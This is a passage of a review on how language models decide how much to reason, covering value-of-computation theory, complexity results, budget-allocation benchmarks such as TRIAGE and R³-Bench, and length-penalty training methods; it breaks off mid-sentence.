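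*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) tests the one-step rule on a very simple problem. An agent predicts which of two things will happen, such as a share price going up or down, and earns 1 if it is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. Each step of deliberation produces a noisy hint and subtracts a fixed amount from the agent's earnings. An agent that starts with no idea how likely a rise is, and gets one hint in favour of it, should put the chance of a rise at two-thirds. A second hint would either agree with the first or cancel it out, and neither result would give the agent a reason to predict a fall. The second hint is therefore worth nothing by itself, and an agent following the one-step rule stops, however small the deduction. Two more hints could reverse the prediction, and they would raise the chance of being right from 66.7% to 70%.

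The remedy is to define the value of a computation as what the agent gains by carrying it out and then continuing in the best possible way, minus a penalty for every step it takes. This definition, which Callaway and colleagues use, gives the right decision in both examples, but it requires the agent to work out what it would do at every later step.

The one-step rule may stop too early, but it will never continue too long if the agent's beliefs are accurate. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved in *Selecting Computations* that whenever this rule continues, the best possible policy continues too. The rule makes no mistakes when returns diminish, meaning that each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) point out in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* that returns tend to diminish, but usually not throughout.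 Many algorithms have to set a problem up before they make any progress, and an algorithm that has stopped making progress may start again when it switches to a different kind of step.

Russell and Wefald acknowledged this weakness in the abstract of *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), where they called the single-step assumption "untenable in general". Yet their program for the board game Othello, which relied on that assumption, soundly beat a standard search method while examining far fewer positions.

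Looking further ahead can make an agent perform worse. In *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015) simulated an agent that had to cross a windy grid and was penalized for time spent planning. When the agent forecast the results of several rounds of planning, the forecast errors accumulated and it performed poorly. Their preferred method looks only one round ahead but repeats the calculation after every round. In one grid, this method beat every fixed planning schedule they tried, including the best-tuned ones. It performed poorly in another grid, where the wind blew the agent away from its goal during planning.

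This method also assumes that the next round of planning will improve the estimates by no more than the last one did. This is reasonable for an algorithm that converges steadily. But if a language model's first 1,000 tokens had added nothing, the method would predict no gain from the next 1,000, so the model would stop and miss the gain of 0.26.

#### How much reasoning can ever be worth

Hay and colleagues also proved a limit on how much reasoning the best policy uses on average. Reasoning can add no more than the gap between the agent's current prospects and its prospects with perfect information. For a model with a 70% chance of being right, that gap is at most 0.30. At 0.02 per 1,000 tokens, the best policy would use no more than 15,000 further tokens on average.

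A single run can still take well over the average number of tests. In one of their examples, the agent compares an option that succeeds half the time with one that succeeds either a third or two-thirds of the time. Good and bad results can cancel out and return the agent to exactly the beliefs it started with. If testing was worthwhile at the start, it is still worthwhile now, so there is no number of tests after which the agent should always stop. But when the second option's success rate could be anything from 0 to 1, each test makes the agent's belief firmer, and if each test reduces the agent's payoff by 0.01, the best policy never runs more than 22 tests.

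A language model is probably closer to the second case. It can't recover the tokens it has already used, so they shouldn't in themselves affect whether it stops. But 20,000 tokens without progress are evidence that it can't solve the problem, so it should rarely face the same decision it faced at the start.

### Deciding whether to think is also thinking

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) opens by quoting the statistician Leonard Savage, who raised this difficulty in 1967. Standard decision theory requires people to act on everything that follows logically from what they know. Someone betting on a remote digit of π would therefore have to compute the digit, even if that cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the effort of thinking without leading to paradox.

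Lipman's example is a choice between a certain $100 and a payment that depends on a 500-digit number. The payment is nothing if the number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent has all the information that determines the better choice but doesn't know which choice is better. It could test the number or look for a shortcut. But it may not know how long each method would take, so it also has to decide which method to use, and perhaps how to make that decision.

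*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, a philosophy paper, labels these problems D0, D1, D2 and so on. D0 would be the choice between the two payments, D1 would add the methods for making that choice, and D2 the methods for choosing a method. The effort needed to solve these problems rises quickly from one level to the next, while the benefit of going up a level soon shrinks. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), one reason the effort rises for machines is that the number of states and actions to consider grows at every level.

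Lipman proved that the sequence ends in a mathematical sense. If it continues beyond all the finite levels, it eventually reaches a set of options that already includes every way the agent could improve its view of those options. A theorist can then assume without contradiction that the agent picks whichever option looks best. That answers Savage's worry about paradox, but it doesn't help the agent, because no one could actually carry out the infinite sequence in the theorist's model.

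#### Cheap approximations

The practical replies all cut the regress short. One is to decide how much to think using so little computation that optimising the decision would gain little. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, calculated how to divide computational resources between reasoning about how to solve a problem and solving it, and added a constant for the resources used in calculating the division.

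The invented problems at the start show why this can be enough. Choosing the better trace for each problem was worth the equivalent of about 2,900 tokens. If a model could make that choice with a 50-token check, it would keep nearly all of the benefit, and deliberating about whether to skip the check could save at most 50 tokens. However, a check that short may be inaccurate.

#### Learned policies

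Another reply is to do the computationally demanding part in advance. Callaway and colleagues observed that the value of deliberating usually lies between the gain from a single further step and the gain from perfect information, both of which are easy to calculate. Their method estimates it as a weighted average of the two, minus a weighted penalty for computing. On more complicated problems, it adds a third quantity, the gain from perfect information about only the part of the problem that a computation concerns. It finds the weights by trial and error, keeping those that produce the highest reward in practice runs.

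On the prediction task, the learned policy earned at most 5.19% less than the best possible one, however large the penalty for using a hint. It did 20.3% better on average than the one-step rule. Once the weights are set, using them takes very little computation. But the agent had two advantages over a language model: it never had more than 29 hints to consider, and it knew exactly how each hint would change its beliefs.

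#### Bounded optimality

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) define optimality for whole programs rather than for individual moves or computations. A chess program that always finds the right move is useless if it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. A program that picks the best computation for every move has a similar problem, because the picking takes time too. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine would do better in the same environment. This definition already accounts for any time the program spends reasoning about its own reasoning. The program also doesn't have to work out whether its own design is optimal, because the designer has already done that.

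For a language model, training selects the program, as a designer otherwise would. The best program may not estimate the value of computation at all, since a trained tendency to produce the end token at about the right time could work better than explicit deliberation over when to stop. But a program is bounded-optimal only for a particular environment, so a habit that suits competition mathematics may not suit legal questions. Training also doesn't necessarily find the best program, and if the reward doesn't penalize token use, the optimum differs from the one a paying user wants.

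Judging programs instead of single decisions also changes what counts as a mistake. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* describes a traveller who books the first hotel room that costs less than $150, is within five miles of a conference and meets a few other conditions. This saves effort, but the traveller may miss an excellent $100 room six miles away. The paper assesses the rule and the choice separately, whereas many theorists would call the booking rational because a sensible rule produced it. On the paper's view, a model that stops after 1,000 tokens and gets the answer wrong may have made a poor choice while following a good rule. Only its results over many problems would show whether the rule was good.

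### How hard is the ideal decision to compute?

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that several basic forms of metareasoning are computationally hard. Dividing time among several problems is NP-complete, even for an agent that can predict exactly how much each problem would benefit. Deciding which of several options to evaluate first is NP-hard, even when each option needs at most one test with two possible results. Choosing which questions to ask to identify one's situation is PSPACE-hard. No algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as difficult.

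One of their examples illustrates why. A robot comes to a gap that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Climbing down a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1, walking away is worth 0, and a wrong guess destroys the robot. It has three tests, none of them conclusive in every case. If it has time for one, it should check whether it is inside a building, which gives an expected value of 1/3. If it has time for two, it should first drop an object and listen for it to land, then choose the next test based on what it hears. That plan is worth 5/12, while any plan that begins with the building test is worth 1/3. The best first test depends on what could follow it, and the number of possible plans grows very quickly as tests are added.

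Lin and colleagues show that if an agent plans with a given algorithm and can pause it at any point to act, finding the best times to think and to act is at most polynomially harder than running the algorithm. But their proof relies on running the algorithm to the end, recording every stage, and then calculating when it would have been best to stop, so the agent has already done the computation that stopping early would have saved. Experiments that cut finished traces to find the first right answer have the same limitation, because they show where a model could have stopped only after it has written the whole trace.

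The proof also assumes that the agent knows in advance how its own thinking will unfold. Without that knowledge, the agent has to learn from experience. Lin and colleagues conclude that optimal metareasoning is "utterly impractical" and turn to approximations.

Conitzer and Sandholm's proofs show that, unless P = NP, no fast policy can be exactly optimal in every possible case, including contrived ones. A learned policy can still be fast and nearly optimal on the problems a model actually meets, and Conitzer and Sandholm write that they don't intend their results as an argument against metareasoning. However, the proofs don't show that a policy that works on familiar problems will work on new ones.

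Whether to continue or stop may not be hard to compute. When Hay and colleagues' agent compares an option whose value it knows with one whose value it doesn't, a computer can find the best policy in time proportional to 1/c², where c is the penalty for each test. Dividing time among problems, as in Conitzer and Sandholm's work, also becomes easy if returns diminish on every problem. A language model's difficulty is estimating the probabilities that these calculations start from.

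### Training on the value of reasoning

In October 2024, De Sabbata and colleagues turned the value of computation into a training reward for language models. For a question x with correct answer y, a reasoning trace z earns

reward = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ × length of z

Here π(y | z, x) is the probability the model gives to the correct answer after the trace, π(y | x) is the probability it gives without one, and γ (gamma) is the penalty per token. If a trace raises the probability from 10% to 80%, the first two terms come to log 8, or about 2.08.

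The reward covers the whole trace, so it avoids the one-step problem. If a stretch of reasoning adds nothing at first but helps later, the reward penalizes only its length. Calculating the reward also requires the correct answer, so the reward measures what a finished trace achieved, whereas the value of computation concerns what an unfinished trace can be expected to achieve. Ideally, a model trained on many such traces would learn when reasoning tends to help.

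The logarithm makes a bigger difference because it rewards proportional improvements. Going from 10% to 11% earns 0.095, while going from 70% to 74% earns only 0.056. That reverses the order of the two examples above, where the second improvement was worth 1,000 tokens and the first wasn't. A trace that raised the probability from 0.1% to 1% would earn more than one that raised it from 11% to 99%, though few users would find it more useful.

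Training works as follows:

1. The model writes four traces for each question.
2. The reward scores each trace, and the method subtracts the average score for that question.
3. The method keeps the traces that scored above average and trains the original model to imitate them.
4. The newly trained model writes the next set of traces. There are five rounds in all, using up to 4,096 questions on science, common sense, school mathematics and logic.

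The method rewards a trace for being more efficient than the alternatives and does not directly test whether the model should have reasoned, so it can keep a trace that wasn't worth writing. The researchers set γ at 0.1. If that is the penalty for each token, a 150-token trace incurs a penalty of 15, as large as the reward for raising the probability of the right answer from 0.00003% to 100%. Almost any trace would then score worse than no reasoning at all, yet the shortest useful one would still score above its group's average.

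The table compares the results with those of three other methods. "Prompted" models saw five worked examples. STaR is an earlier training method that keeps every trace with a right answer, whatever its length. Accuracy is an average over the question sets, rescaled to make them comparable.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | No reasoning | 33.5% | 0 |
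| Llama 3.2 3B | Prompted | 34.8% | 262 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Value-of-computation reward | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No reasoning | 45.8% | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted | 56.4% | 254 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Value-of-computation reward | 63.5% | 146 |

The new reward cut tokens by 23% and 32% compared with STaR. Accuracy was slightly higher, but the margins of error overlap, so it is safer to conclude only that the models did about as well with less reasoning.

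De Sabbata and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned to reason selectively or just to write less. They called a question easy if the untrained model could answer it without reasoning, and hard otherwise. All the methods led to shorter traces on easy questions, but the new reward widened the difference, with traces up to 50.3% shorter for the smaller model. However, the untrained models did badly without reasoning mainly on the mathematics and logic questions, so these must make up a large share of the hard group. A model could therefore produce much of the difference by recognising the type of question, without judging how much reasoning would help on that particular one.

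These early results come from small models that had not previously been trained in long reasoning and wrote a couple of hundred tokens per question. They show that a penalty on tokens can remove some waste. It is much less clear that the same reward would work on traces of 10,000 tokens or more, where a model may write many tokens before its chance of success changes.

#### Changing the method as well as the length

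A model that is stuck may gain more from trying a different approach than from spending another 1,000 tokens on the same one. *LLMs Need a Bayesian Meta-Reasoning Framework for More Robust and Generalizable Reasoning*, a 2025 position paper, emphasizes this kind of change. It proposes that models combine self-awareness, monitoring, evaluation, regulation and "meta-reflection" to refine their reasoning strategies and carry what they learn from one kind of task to another. "Bayesian" means holding beliefs as probabilities and revising them as evidence comes in.

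The value of computation already covers a change of method, since each method is a different computation c. The proposal adds learning across tasks, which could give a model some basis for estimating how well a method will work on a new problem. It is still a proposal, and its components describe what a model should be able to do more than how to build one.

Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, suggest instead that a model should stop at the first step where its output is sufficient for the task, within limits such as cost. This rule needs no forecast of future gains, but the model must be able to recognise a sufficient answer. On a problem it can't solve, it will continue until it reaches a limit, whereas a model that expected no gain would stop at once. Ji and colleagues also hold that monitoring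 counts as metacognition only if its results are available for evaluation or control.

### What the model would have to estimate

To make the decision explicitly, a model would need to estimate:

1. The chance that its current best answer is right. Stated confidence and most of the probes are estimates of this quantity.
2. How that chance would change with more reasoning, at several lengths and not only over the next 1,000 tokens. This includes the risk of replacing a right answer with a wrong one.
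3. Whether a different method would bring a larger gain for the same number of tokens.
4. How many tokens the extra reasoning would take, and what the tokens and the delay would cost the user.
5. How much a right answer is worth to the user, how much harm a wrong one would do, and whether declining to answer would be better than either continuing or guessing.
6. How much computation it would take to estimate all of this, and whether a simpler rule would do nearly as well.

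## Can a model divide a limited budget among several problems?

When several problems share a fixed budget, a token spent on one is worth whatever the others could have gained from it, so nobody has to assign it a value. A model working on a single problem can waste 3,000 tokens without lowering its score, losing only money and time. With a shared budget, it loses a point if those tokens would have solved another problem. A shared budget therefore tests both how accurate a model's self-estimates are and how it uses them.

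Suppose a model has 10,000 tokens for three problems worth one point each. It can solve all of them, at a cost of 8,000, 4,000 and 5,000 tokens. If it takes them in order, it has 2,000 tokens left after the first, too few for either of the others, and scores 1. The best plan is to skip the first and solve the other two for 9,000 tokens, which scores 2. If the model took the problems in a random order and stopped at the first one it couldn't afford, two of the six possible orders would score 2 and four would score 1, for an average of 1.33. A plan's efficiency compares it with both:

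efficiency = (score − random average) / (best score − random average)

Taking the problems in order gives an efficiency of (1 − 1.33) / (2 − 1.33) = −0.5. A random order averages 0, and the best plan gets 1. Efficiency can fall well below −1, since a model that solved nothing here would get −2.

When all problems are worth the same, a model that knew how much reasoning each one needs could easily find the best plan. It would skip the problems it can't solve and work through the rest in order, starting with the one that needs the least reasoning. Conitzer and Sandholm's proof that dividing time among problems is NP-complete doesn't apply to this simple case, so a bad plan means that the model either estimated badly or didn't use its estimates.

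### Committing to a plan in advance

The efficiency scale comes from *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026), which tested 20 models, ten of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 30 configurations. The 1,299 problems covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science, programming and various expert subjects, and were grouped into pools of about 30. Each model first attempted every problem once, separately, while the researchers recorded the result and the tokens used. They then showed the model a whole pool and gave it a budget of half the tokens it had used on that pool. The model listed the problems it would attempt, in order, with a token allocation for each.

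The models never carried out these plans. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta scored them against the recorded attempts in two ways. When allocations are advisory, each problem uses as many tokens as it did in the recorded attempt, regardless of its allocation, and scoring stops at the first problem that doesn't fit in the remaining budget. When allocations are binding, a problem earns its point only if its allocation covers the tokens used in the recorded attempt, and the full allocation is deducted from the budget whether or not it was large enough.

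The budget and the best plan both come from a model's own record, so a model that is weak at solving problems can still earn a perfect score for planning, but few models came close. With advisory allocations, mean efficiency was 0.10, barely better than a random order, and the plans missed about half of the points available to the best plan. With binding allocations, mean efficiency was −0.60, and the plans missed 88% of the points available to the best plan.

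The models showed some ability to choose problems they could solve. In one set of plans, they had originally solved about 40% of the problems their plans reached and 26% of those they left out. Part of that difference may arise only because they left out more problems on the hardest benchmarks.

#### Too few tokens for each problem

Most of the loss under binding allocations came from underestimating how many tokens the problems needed. The models gave 80% of their chosen problems fewer tokens than they had used on them before, and the median shortfall was a factor of four. In the example above, a model that chose the right two problems but allocated 3,000 tokens to each would solve neither and leave 4,000 tokens unused.

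Al Nazi and Roy Dipta rescored one set of plans with different allocations, keeping the same problems, order and total budget:

| Allocation | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| The model's own, binding | −0.57 |
| An equal share of the budget for each chosen problem | −0.13 |
| Each problem's recorded cost plus 20% | 0.12 |
| The model's own, advisory | 0.21 |

No real planner could use the recorded amounts of reasoning, but any planner can divide a budget equally. An equal split recovered 57% of the gap between binding and advisory scores, so the models would have done better splitting the budget equally than estimating how much reasoning each problem needed. An equal split probably helps partly because it uses the whole budget, while the models' low estimates would often leave some unused.

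The models might have planned badly because they couldn't tell which problems they were unable to solve. To rule this out, Al Nazi and Roy Dipta had ten configurations plan for pools made up only of problems they had already solved. Efficiency with binding allocations was still negative in 66 of 71 pools, with a median of −1.69. That is lower than the same configurations' median of −0.92 on ordinary pools, but it doesn't necessarily mean they planned worse. A random order does relatively well when every problem is solvable, so the gap between the random and best scores is smaller and each lost point lowers efficiency more.

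On these solved pools, the models still gave 79% of their chosen problems too few tokens. They placed the problem that needed fewer tokens first in 61.5% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. So they could rank problems somewhat better than chance but were poor at estimating how many tokens each needed, much as a model's stated confidence can partly separate right answers from wrong ones and still be badly calibrated.

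#### Does extended reasoning help with planning?

Extended reasoning usually made models better at solving problems, but not consistently better at planning. With extended reasoning, DeepSeek V3's efficiency under advisory allocations rose from 0.21 to 0.69 on AIME problems but fell from 0.37 to −0.69 on programming problems. The AIME figures are especially uncertain because they come from only two pools. The planning task also differs between the two modes, because a model that will solve problems with extended reasoning has to predict the length of much longer traces. Lugoloobi and colleagues similarly found that probes predicted success less accurately as GPT-OSS reasoned more.

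The benefit of extended reasoning was clearer when some questions had no answer. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta replaced between a quarter and all of the questions in science pools with unanswerable ones from AbstentionBench. The ten models tested in both modes left 26% of the unanswerable questions out of their plans without extended reasoning and 47% with it. A model could score high by leaving out every question, so the researchers also subtracted the share of answerable questions it left out. With extended reasoning, this difference rose from 0.14 to 0.45 on average, and it rose for all ten models.

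Reasoning models were worse at abstaining in AbstentionBench itself, but that benchmark required a response to every question. In TRIAGE, a model only has to leave a question off a list. The two results are compatible if reasoning helps a model notice a defective question but also makes it more inclined to answer once it has started.

Even so, across all 30 configurations, the models allocated 51% of their planned tokens to unanswerable questions. An even split across every question in the pools would have allocated 62.5%.

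#### Is an earlier attempt a fair standard?

Whether a single recorded attempt succeeds depends partly on luck. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta had models attempt problems three times, all three results agreed in 83% of cases. The best plan is chosen using knowledge of which attempts happened to succeed, which no model could predict, so even a model that knew its exact chances of success would usually score below 1. But luck can't explain the gap between advisory and binding scores, because both come from the same plans and the same record. The budget used also varied too little between attempts to explain a fourfold shortfall, with a standard deviation of 13% of the mean.

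A more serious objection is that a model might write a shorter solution if it knew it had only 3,000 tokens, whereas the binding score assumes it would use as many tokens as before and fail. To check this, the researchers told three models their own allocations and had them solve the problems again. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed within its allocation 37% of the time, GLM 5.1 16% and Kimi K2.5 6%. The allocations were therefore poor predictions of how many tokens the models would use, even when the models knew the allocations.

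However, accuracy rose for all three models, including from 10% to 61% for GLM 5.1 on AIME. GLM's original attempts on those problems had a limit of 4,096 tokens, so some of its recorded failures may have been unfinished solutions. A plan that included such a problem would lose points for a sensible choice.

TRIAGE also measures only planning without feedback, whereas a model could revise its plan as it works, as people do in exams. In a small trial on six pools, the same three models revised their plans after each problem. Two scored higher than they had with their original plans and Gemini scored lower, but the models also made new attempts at the problems, so luck may explain part of the differences. Replanning used on average three times as many tokens as solving the problems. Those tokens weren't counted against the budget, and if they had been, little would have remained for solving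 problems.

### Sitting an exam in one trace

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, let models decide how to divide a budget as they worked. Each model saw an exam of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with the points for each question shown, and had one token budget for a single reasoning trace covering all of them. It could skip questions, take them in any order and return to them. The researchers asked for the answers separately after the trace ended, so that writing them out didn't use up the budget.

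The researchers tested five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Qwen3 families, and the more capable DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. They approximated effort by assigning each stretch of the trace to the question the model had last named. The table gives average correlations across the seven models. The correlations for position control for difficulty, and vice versa.

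| Correlation between | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Effort and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Effort and points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Order of work and position | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and used less of the budget on the later ones, especially in long exams. In 20-question exams, the five smaller models did substantial work on an average of 40% of the questions, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash did so on 23%.

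It is reasonable to skip some questions when the budget is too small for all of them, but the models tested chose poorly which ones to skip. Fan and colleagues ranked the questions in each 10-question exam by points per token, using the tokens a model needed when it solved each question alone. The questions that models worked on overlapped 59% with the highest-ranked ones, the same as a random selection would, and 76% with the earliest ones. About a third of the tokens went to questions that the model had failed even when it was given each one alone with up to 40,960 tokens.

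A model can't look up how many tokens a question will take, so some of these errors come from poor self-evaluation. But the prompt gave the points, and a model needs no self-knowledge to prefer a 15-point question to a 2-point one, so ignoring the points is a failure of control. This failure matters less in a five-question exam, where a model may have enough tokens for most of the questions, than in a 20-question exam, where the correlation between effort and points was still only 0.11.

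#### Changing the prompt, the order and the points

When told to plan how to use their tokens, the five smaller models worked on 54% of the questions in 20-question exams, up from 40%. But they still followed the order of the exam almost as closely as before, and the correlation between their effort on a question and the points it was worth fell from 0.16 to 0.08. They spread their tokens more evenly without directing them to the questions worth most. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, given the same instruction, worked on no more questions than before and followed the order of the exam more closely.

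Fan and colleagues also made the easiest questions worth the most points, then compared scores with the easy questions first and with the hard ones first. A model that answers the questions in order does well when the easy ones come first, but uses up its budget on questions worth few points when the hard ones do. DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro scored 16 and 19 percentage points lower with the hard questions first.

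Most of the smaller models lost little or nothing, and the paper's conclusion that models hardly adapt seems too strong for some of them. When the hard questions came first, the correlation between Qwen3-32B's order of work and the exam's order was 0.55 if hard questions were worth more, 0.26 if all questions were worth the same, and −0.25 if easy questions were worth more. The questions and their order were the same each time, so the model must have been responding to the points. It did not respond to randomly assigned points, and it may have done so here because the easy questions were also the valuable ones.

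For comparison, Fan and colleagues had the models solve each question separately with an equal share of the budget. With five questions, the models did 2.6 percentage points better when they divided the budget themselves. With 20 questions, all seven models did worse when they divided it themselves, by an average of 5 points. This comparison slightly favours the equal split, since a model that sees one question at a time can't be distracted by the others.

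The pattern was even stronger on a second set of problems, in which four of the models predicted the output of short Python programs. They worked through these almost exactly in the order given, and their effort was almost uncorrelated with points (about 0.02).

### Newer models under an enforced limit

Stronger models waste less of a budget in some settings, but they also have trouble dividing it among problems. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models and reported its main results for six, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both since overtaken. Each contest had six problems in mathematics, competitive programming or abstract reasoning, and the budget was either 20% or 80% of what the models used without a limit. The budget was counted in tokens when the models worked without tools, and in actions when they worked as agents that could run code.

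The researchers ran each problem alone five times at each of several budget levels to calculate which division of the shared budget would have given the highest expected score. That expected score was higher than the model's actual score in 71 of 72 comparisons and equal in the other. When the model had no tools, the difference averaged 1.16 correct answers out of six.

The 71 wins are weaker evidence of poor planning than they seem. The calculation uses success rates that the model could not have known, and with only five runs at each level, it will sometimes favour a problem because of lucky results. Even an excellent planner would fall somewhat short of the reference, so the size of the gap is more informative than its existence. Claude Opus 4.8 with tools came within about 4% of the reference in mathematics and abstract reasoning, but fell 37% short in programming under the tighter limit.

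The agents could see how much of their budget was left, but they often didn't adjust. Wang and colleagues examined why the agents missed problems that the reference would have solved. Under the tight limit, the most common reason for four of the six models was that they had spent the budget on other problems. Under the looser limit, the most common reason for four models was that they had made some progress and then stopped. Three models, including GPT-5.5, were in both groups of four, so the same model can reason too long on one problem and give up too early on another.

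The longer prompt doesn't seem to be the main cause. When two of the models saw all six problems but had to solve only one, their accuracy fell by an average of 1.1 percentage points.

A simple rule sometimes made up for poor judgement. Wang and colleagues required three of the agents to take one step on every problem before taking a second step on any. In programming, all three improved, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 2.60 correct answers to 4.10, against a reference of 4.90. But in abstract reasoning, Hy-3 dropped from 1.22 to 0.48. The researchers suggest that a first step is more useful in programming because running the code shows whether more work is likely to help. On the other problems, a first step may use up an action without revealing much.

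### Can training teach a model to skip?

*ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to divide a budget among three mathematics problems that it had to answer in a fixed order. Before each problem, the model wrote a tag to predict the length of its solution (fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512) or to skip the problem.

In training, the model first imitated its own correct solutions, with tags that matched their actual length, and learned to skip problems it had repeatedly failed. Reinforcement learning then gave it a point for each right answer with an accurate tag, under a limit of 1,024 tokens for all three problems. Skipping a problem added no points, so it raised the score only when the saved tokens helped the model solve a later one.

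The table shows the average score out of 3 on papers that put harder problems early. Zhao and colleagues also trained a version without tags, which they rewarded only for right answers.

| Training | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Imitation with tags | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, with tags | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning, without tags | 1.19 | 0.68 |

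Training clearly helped, but predicting how many tokens each problem needs accounts for only part of the gain. At the 1,024-token limit used in training, the model without prediction tags did slightly better than the model with them. The tags helped at 512 tokens, where neither version had trained. A model trained only for right answers may learn habits that suit one budget, while explicit predictions give it something to adjust when the budget changes.

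The trained model also became better at solving problems briefly. When the same problems came in order from easy to hard, its score with 1,024 tokens rose from 0.72 to 1.15, although that order already lets a model reach the easy problems before its tokens run out. Training also nearly removed the penalty for a bad order. When the harder problems came early, the untrained model lost 0.23 points and the trained model lost 0.03.

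In one example, the fully trained model solved the first two problems in about 183 tokens, while the model that had completed only the imitation stage took 297 and reached the token limit before starting the third. Neither model chose to skip a problem, so the gain came from shorter solutions.

Skipping may not require much self-knowledge here either. Every exam paper contained one school word problem, one harder competition problem and one AIME problem, which a model of this size rarely solves. The model could therefore learn to skip anything that looks like an AIME problem without judging whether it can solve that particular one. A stricter test would use problems from a single source, only some of which the model can solve.

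When Zhao and colleagues told the untrained model to plan by assessing all three problems before starting, its score with 1,024 tokens fell from 0.49 to 0.28. The plan used tokens that the model could otherwise have spent on the solutions.

Even the trained model didn't always change its plan when a prediction turned out to be wrong. On one test paper with a 512-token limit, it skipped a difficult first problem and predicted that the second, finding the smallest five-digit palindrome divisible by 11, would take fewer than 256 tokens. It tried 10001, 11111, 12221 and so on, passed its estimate and kept going until the budget ran out. It never reached the third problem, which only required adding up how many football matches a boy had played in a week.

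## How do existing methods adjust reasoning length, and where do they fail?

A method for shortening reasoning needs a way to decide when the model should stop. Some methods train the model to stop sooner by penalising long traces, or train it to commit to a length limit before it starts. Others monitor the trace for signs that the answer will no longer change, or use a separate controller to decide. All of them rely on an estimate of how much reasoning a problem needs, though the estimate often doesn't come from the model itself.

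### Penalising length in training

Aggarwal and Welleck's L1 (2025) takes the estimate from the prompt, which requests a number of tokens. The reward in training is

reward = c − α × |tokens requested − tokens written|

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is the penalty per token. Suppose α is 0.0003 and the prompt requests 2,000 tokens. A right answer after 3,000 tokens earns 0.7. A right answer after 6,000 earns −0.2, which is worse than a wrong answer of exactly the requested length. A right answer after 500 tokens earns only 0.55, so the model would do better to pad it. (A variant treats the number as an upper limit, which removes the reason to pad.)

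L1 therefore depends on the prompt giving a suitable length, and the person who writes the prompt may not know how much work the problem needs. Ha, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *From “Aha Moments” to Controllable Thinking*, applied L1's training method to a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Across five sets of mathematics problems, the trained model wrote 25% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 71.2% to 66.4%. They were testing L1 as a rival to their own method, and the result depends heavily on the lengths given in the prompts.

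Other methods drop the target and deduct from the reward for every token. Suppose a model solves a problem in all four attempts, using 2,000 tokens in three of them and 8,000 in the other. If a correct answer earns 1 and every 1,000 tokens deducts 0.1, the rewards are 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. The long attempt falls below the average of 0.65, so group-based training makes it less likely even though it was right. If all four attempts at another problem are wrong, training still favours the shortest one. The model can raise its reward on both problems by writing less, without distinguishing between them.

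A flat length penalty can produce some adaptation, because the reward for right answers counteracts it on problems that need long traces. *ADaPT* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary training with TLMRE, an earlier method that adds a length penalty. On common-sense questions, TLMRE's responses were 48% shorter and accuracy fell by 1.5 percentage points. On olympiad problems, its responses were only 2% shorter, yet accuracy fell by 3 points.

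Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning*, want the penalty to depend on difficulty, so that a model shortens its reasoning on easy problems and keeps it on hard ones. They score a problem's difficulty, D, mainly by the length of a strong model's solution, and deduct

penalty = min(0.5, tokens / 9,000) × (D + 0.8)

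D runs from 0.2 to 1.8, so the formula as printed penalizes length more on harder problems, the opposite of what Wan and colleagues intend. An 1,800-token response loses 0.20 on the easiest problems and 0.52 on the hardest. Before the penalty, a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −0.2. On the hardest problems, a right answer after 4,500 tokens therefore scores −0.30, lower than the −0.26 for a wrong answer after 200 tokens. Wan and colleagues report shorter responses with no loss of accuracy, and their training problems may have been easy enough to keep the penalty small. But a model could not learn from this reward to reserve long reasoning for hard problems.

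### Committing to a budget, a difficulty or a mode

SelfBudgeter (2025) trains a model to write down a token budget before it reasons and then keep to it. This requires the same forecast that models without such training made badly in TRIAGE.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AdaCtrl*, ask for something coarser. Their models open each response with one of two tags, Easy or Hard. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on 8,000 mathematics solutions, half of them short and tagged Easy, and half of them long traces from DeepSeek-R1 and tagged Hard. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model made 16 attempts at each problem, and the problem counted as easy if more than 62.5% of them were right. The correct tag therefore depends on the model's own record and can change as the model improves. Each attempt earned

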